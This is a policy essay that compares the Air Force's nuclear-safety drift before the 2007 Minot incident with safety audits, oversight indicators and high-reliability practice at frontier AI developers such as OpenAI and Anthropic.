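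Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises a different doubt about Amodei's essay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that's wrong, evaluators could confirm that a company followed every procedure even though the procedures themselves were inadequate.

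Adding embedded evaluators on top of auditors, government tests and reports for several regulators would also take up more staff time. Overlapping inspections left Air Force units too little time to correct their faults. At an AI developer, the same few safety researchers would probably have to answer questions from all the evaluators, auditors and regulators.

### Ratings that outsiders can't change

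Independent inspectors issued five failing verdicts after the 2007 flight, but none changed the Air Force's official ratings. The accord could produce the same result. If an auditor says a company's controls don't work and its executives disagree, the company's own directors decide who is right. They may side with the auditor, but outsiders might never learn about the dispute.

A proposed federal system would have a similar weakness. It would require the government to evaluate a model before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. It adds that with about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent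 than building a new industry of private assessors.

The European Commission can overrule a company, but only once a model is on the EU market or about to be. American officials have delayed releases earlier in the process. But their influence depends on companies wanting to please the government, and a future official could use it for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, would give the authorities legal power to block risky models. That would make it clearer who is responsible for the decision.

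Even without such a power, it would help if each company published the auditor's conclusion in the auditor's own words and explained in writing any decision to go ahead despite an objection. This would keep the stricter judgment on the public record, though it wouldn't prevent a bad release.

### Checks that everyone passes

An audit can also be too narrow to find a problem. Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are working. Air Force inspectors did something similar when they checked crews against the current rules, and they missed that those rules no longer required custody signatures. If a developer stops monitoring one kind of test and removes the requirement from its standards, an auditor using the new standards will find full compliance. To catch the change, the auditor would need the old versions and permission to ask why the standards changed.

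Letting a company choose its auditor makes this worse. If five qualified auditors each had an independent 60 percent chance of failing a particular company, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one would pass it. A company that can guess which one is lenient has a good chance of passing without improving anything. Anthropic's proposal tries to prevent this "evaluator shopping" by having someone other than the developer rate and assign evaluators, who would have no financial ties to the developer. The accord's published terms contain no such rule.

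Tests that outsiders choose for themselves don't have this problem. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a third of the companies in the latest AI Safety Index failed, and that a new tracker found wide differences in how safely leading models behave as agents, with models that anyone can download doing worst. Neither the index nor the tracker can force a company to do anything.

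If all six companies pass their first audits in 2027, their controls could be good or the audits could have been easy. Auditors could help outsiders tell which by publishing what they tested, how many faults they found, and whether they watched the controls on an ordinary working day.

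## Nuclear warning signs applied to AI developers

The nuclear reviewers relied heavily on facts that someone with access could have checked before August 2007, such as ranks, vacancies and pass rates. Most of these have a rough equivalent at a frontier AI developer. Anyone who tracked those equivalents for several years might notice a decline in safety before an accident made it obvious.

### Eight indicators

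The nuclear values below come from the Defense Science Board and Schlesinger's task force. The AI measures and warning readings are inferences from them.

| Indicator | Nuclear value | Nearest measure at an AI developer | Public data | Reading that would suggest drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of focus | Air Force headquarters staff: two-star general in 1990, colonel in 2007 | Rank of the most senior person who works mainly on safety | Job titles, often through leaks | Rank falls, or the job gains other duties |
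| Share of staff time | B-52 crews: 5 to 20 percent on nuclear duties | Share of working hours and computing power that goes to safety | A few company estimates | Share falls over several releases and better tools don't explain it |
| Unfilled safety posts | 13 of 31 in the Air Force component of Strategic Command | Safety jobs that are vacant or have interim holders | Job advertisements and some departures | Posts stay empty through a major release |
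| Experience of checkers | Inspectors' average: 8.5 years in 2003, 4.9 in 2007 | Years spent testing models, and number of earlier launches reviewed | Only for a few leaders | Experience falls while the company gets older |
| Shortcuts nobody senior approved | Several at the B-52 bases, without adequate review above the wing | Skipped or shortened tests, and who approved each one | Rare self-reports | Staff know of exceptions that no record lists |
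| Age and clarity of procedures | More than 100 pages of "clarification" for missile units | Date of each internal procedure, and whether teams read it the same way | Frameworks, but not internal procedures | Staff give different answers to the same question |
| Pass rates that never fall | 18 of 18 surety inspections in fiscal 2006 and 2007 | Share of safety reviews that delay or change a release | A few announced delays | Every review ends in approval while models become more dangerous |
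| Earlier warnings left unanswered | Reports in 1995, 1998 and 2006 | Time between a warning and a documented response | Mostly after incidents | The same warning returns in successive reports |

The level of focus is the only warning sign that outsiders can follow with much confidence. An auditor inside the company could probably measure most of the others within a few weeks, because companies usually know who holds which job, how long tests took and who approved a release.

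The date on a written procedure can be a poor guide to whether the rules people follow are written down in one place. The Air Force had not updated its nuclear deterrence doctrine since 1998, and an instruction on training space and missile crews had been "in coordination" for well over a year because two headquarters disagreed about standards. Meanwhile, staff sent messages to explain or amend the old rules. Schlesinger's task force complained that computer networks had made this too easy, and that speed and convenience had displaced careful drafting. A software company could easily have the same problem, because its safety framework might be six months old while the rules people use are scattered across chat threads. A simple test would be to ask five people separately what counts as a finished evaluation.

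Some shortcuts matter much more than others. The Defense Science Board concluded that when crews stopped signing for bomber weapons, the Air Force had in effect allowed a single failure to defeat the system. An auditor who finds a skipped test should therefore ask which other check would catch the same problem, and whether that check depends on the same assumption as the skipped test.

One Air Force commander called it a "shock" to learn that people weren't following technical orders, although commanders' own staffs and inspectors regularly checked for this. Executives at an AI company could also write down what they expect an audit to find before it starts. If they are badly wrong, bad news probably isn't reaching them.

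One bad indicator would mean little. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight indicators has a 20 percent chance of looking bad in a given year at a healthy company. If they were independent, at least one would look bad 83 percent of the time, but five or more would look bad only about 1 percent of the time. They aren't independent, since one resignation can lower the level of focus, leave a post empty and reduce experience. The nuclear values also come from an organization that people examined because it had failed. The Navy's headquarters staff lost about as much rank as the Air Force's, yet its submarine force stayed in much better shape.

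### Level of focus at OpenAI

OpenAI is the easiest example to use because the press has covered its reorganizations closely. The dates come mainly from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) and Constantin.

| Date | Most senior person working mainly on safety |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, if the new Superalignment team was his main job; otherwise probably Jan Leike, its other leader |
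| End of 2024 | Probably Johannes Heidecke, who had taken over as head of safety systems from Lilian Weng |
| August 2026 | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, if her job is mostly safety; otherwise Saachi Jain, who reports to her |

Whether the level of focus at OpenAI has risen or fallen depends on the starting date. If Sutskever counts, it has fallen since 2023, whether Glaese or Jain holds the position now. It may have risen since the end of 2024, because a vice president probably outranks the head of safety systems. The Defense Science Board could use 1990 as its baseline because the Air Force had kept generals in charge of nuclear forces for decades. OpenAI has no typical year to use, and its Superalignment team lasted only ten months.

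Some details point to instability more than to lower rank. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run preparedness, and he did so for about five months before moving to work on AI that improves itself. Jain was the interim head of safety systems in July while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. In August a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", which could mean the search was over or just be a convenient description.

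The August slowdown of Astra might show how much authority the safety staff have, but Constantin points out that OpenAI has not said who ordered it. Jain's exact rank matters less if she could have ordered it herself, but the slowdown is little evidence of her position if only Sam Altman could. Constantin also notes that people can end up filing warnings with a central risk team instead of acting on them, so spreading the specialists out could be an improvement.

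Constantin proposes watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. OpenAI disclosed a second pause in late September, which is mildly reassuring, though the company was under unusually close scrutiny by then. The status of this indicator is unclear from the public facts. Seeing a month of Glaese's calendar and the record of the August decision would probably settle it.

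### How AI developers differ from the bomber force

AI developers lack the Air Force's long record of settled discipline, which makes drift in the strict sense less likely. It also makes drift harder to see, because outsiders have no earlier period of good practice to compare with. But drift could happen faster at an AI developer. Experienced people in the bomber units kept standards up for several years after headquarters lost interest, and an AI developer has no comparable group to do this if its leaders turn to other things.

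AI safety procedures are also young, and developers rewrite them as the technology changes. One advantage is that the people who wrote a rule are often still around to explain it, whereas most crew members at Minot in 2007 had never met anyone who could explain why their predecessors had signed for each weapon. But each revision can also relax a rule, and frequent revisions make drift harder to see. If a company replaces half of its tests between two models, it is hard to tell whether the company has become more lenient or its tests have improved.

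Competition probably makes safety drift at AI developers more likely. A test that delays a launch by two weeks obviously hurts the developer, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Staff who dislike strict rules can also move to a competitor, which bomber crews could not do. The Air Force's experience was almost the reverse, because its attention to nuclear weapons faded after it lost its Soviet rival. The Defense Science Board wrote that Cold War crews did every task knowing that they had to be able to deliver a weapon if deterrence failed. Later, crews came to see the same work as an exercise. The Soviet threat had kept their attention on the weapons, but competition between AI companies draws attention to what the models can do for customers.

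Competition can make some changes easier to see, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wrote into their frameworks that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did.

Finally, the nuclear arsenal was shrinking, while AI models are becoming more dangerous. A growing hazard should make people less likely to lose interest in safety, because testing is hard to see as outdated when each new model can do something alarming that the last one couldn't.

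But because the hazard is growing, safety can also get worse without any drift. Suppose a developer's tests miss 10 percent of a model's dangerous behaviors, and two years of good work cut this to 5 percent. If the newer model has four times as many dangerous behaviors, the tests will miss twice as many as before. All eight indicators might show no problem, and the company could truthfully say that its testing had improved.

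The same problem makes it riskier to leave safety work alone for a while. Schlesinger's task force found that when Strategic Command took on several new missions after 2002, people assumed the nuclear mission could sustain itself with less oversight. That assumption was wrong even though the weapons hardly changed. An AI developer's models do change, so a safety program left as it was during a busy year of product launches would fall behind them.

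### Other explanations for the AI record

AI developers may have made many of these changes deliberately, under competitive pressure. This explanation fits the changes to published frameworks best, because companies usually announced and explained them. It fits OpenAI's handling of the June 2026 alert poorly, because there is no sign that anyone senior weighed the risk and chose to continue.

Leaders' deliberate decisions can also start drift among their staff, as apparently happened after Air Force leaders downgraded the nuclear mission in the early 1990s. Engineers who see their AI company drop a public commitment may likewise follow internal rules less strictly. This is a guess, but an anonymous survey could test it.

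Developers may instead have learned that some of their early rules were useless. This has surely happened in some cases, because they wrote those rules before anyone had much experience. Anthropic, for example, lengthened the interval between its tests after finding that rushed tests were worse. The Air Force kept too many useless rules, such as one that made warhead crews stop 25 times for the same harmless defect.

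To tell learning from drift, an auditor could ask what a company knew about a rule when it dropped the rule. A clean record isn't enough, because a check with a 10 percent chance of finding a serious problem at each release would still find nothing in 20 releases about one time in eight. Learning can't fully explain the biggest change in Anthropic's policy, because the company never had to carry out its promise to pause.

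Growth can look like decline on several of the indicators. If a company goes from 1,000 to 4,000 employees while its safety staff goes from 100 to 200, the share of employees working on safety halves even though their number doubles. If its staff doubles every year, about half of its employees are always in their first year, even if nobody leaves. Communication also gets harder, because 10 teams make 45 pairs that might need to warn each other, and 30 teams make 435.

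OpenAI's failure to pass on what its staff saw in June could be explained by growth about as well as by drift. One test would be to look at teams whose membership and workload have barely changed. If those teams also respond to alerts more slowly than they did two years ago, growth is a poor explanation. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. A company struggling with growth needs better training and clearer channels, which its staff would probably welcome, but one that has drifted also needs to persuade people that a shortcut they have used safely for years is a bad idea.

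### Whether high-reliability practice fits AI companies

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that people and AI systems doing high-risk work together must function as a high-reliability organization, like an aircraft carrier's crew. His reason was that powerful technology magnifies human failures as well as design errors.

Engineers from older industries have since made similar arguments. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on critical systems such as aircraft flight control to suggest how developers could improve their safety frameworks. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) applies ideas from oil refining and chemicals, where engineers investigate near misses and calculate how likely equipment is to fail.

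*Reflections on safety*, a former spacecraft test engineer's essay on the OECD's AI policy site, starts from the *Challenger* accident. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions. An AI developer could ask its executives and technical staff separately to estimate a similar risk. A gap that large between their answers would be a warning sign even before anyone knew which group was right.

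The essay's example of a strong safety culture is SUBSAFE, a program the US Navy created in 1963, after losing the USS *Thresher*, to protect submarine hulls. No submarine certified under the program has sunk. The USS *Scorpion*, which the Navy had not certified, sank in 1968. This record is impressive, but the cause of the *Scorpion*'s loss is still in dispute, and keeping water out of a hull is much better understood than controlling an AI agent.

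Arnold (2022), in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, was less sure that these practices would transfer. The best-known high-reliability organizations repeat roughly the same task, and their mistakes usually cause trouble quickly. AI research has much slower feedback, and Arnold suspected that dangerous biological research or the design of new aircraft would be a closer match. He expected some habits to carry over, such as tracking failures and auditing daily practice. He was more cautious about letting the person with the most expertise decide, because the best model designer may not think much about security.

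Arnold also looked at hospitals that had deliberately copied high-reliability organizations. In one report, a hospital's serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Arnold found this hard to believe, but later used the hospital's results as a rough lower bound on how long such a culture change takes. Even if that estimate is too pessimistic, a developer that waits until its models are clearly dangerous will probably start too late.

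A reader replying to *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* argued that even the hospital example was misleading, because hospitals had nearly eliminated a few errors that are easy to count while their overall error rate stayed high. The reader also predicted that if AI companies imported expensive practices that didn't suit their work, staff would go through the motions and get used to ignoring them. The Air Force's later history supports this worry, since after 2007 its inspectors were measuring red stickers while launch officers shared test answers.

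In 2021, Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had made. He wanted developers to write hundreds of pages specifying how AI systems should behave and what errors were tolerable.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) answered him. Byrnes had worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. By his account, these engineers first establish exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They then build a detailed model of how it works, and test the device mainly to see whether the measurements match the model.

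Byrnes argued that nobody could do the first step for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because such an AI would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. But he considered these methods the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time. He concluded that developers need the same depth of understanding, that they are nowhere near it, and that they mostly lack the culture and time to reach it.

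Some readers replied that this asked for too much at once. One pointed out that writing long specifications is already a large part of the safety work on current chatbots. Another suggested making models extremely reliable at narrower tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track, which doesn't show how it will handle cold rain.

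Another reader was more hopeful because developers will run many AIs at once, and engineers know how to build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. That works when the parts fail for different reasons, but copies of one model are likely to share flaws, much as everyone handling the missiles at Minot shared a mistaken belief.

Byrnes is right that nobody can write a complete specification for a very capable AI. But his objection is about the model, and much of what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 involved failures of ordinary organizational work. A company can specify who must hear about an alert, who may restart a test and what they must check first. It can rehearse these steps and measure how often people follow them. This would not make a badly misaligned model safe, but it would catch some problems early.

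Cost is a harder objection to answer. A reader who had worked on large cloud systems observed that beyond about 99.9 percent reliability, each further improvement requires far greater sacrifices of money, features and speed than the last. A developer in a close race is unlikely to make those sacrifices throughout the company. It could more realistically apply the strictest standards to the few steps where an error could be irreversible, such as connecting a powerful agent to the internet or releasing a model that anyone can download.
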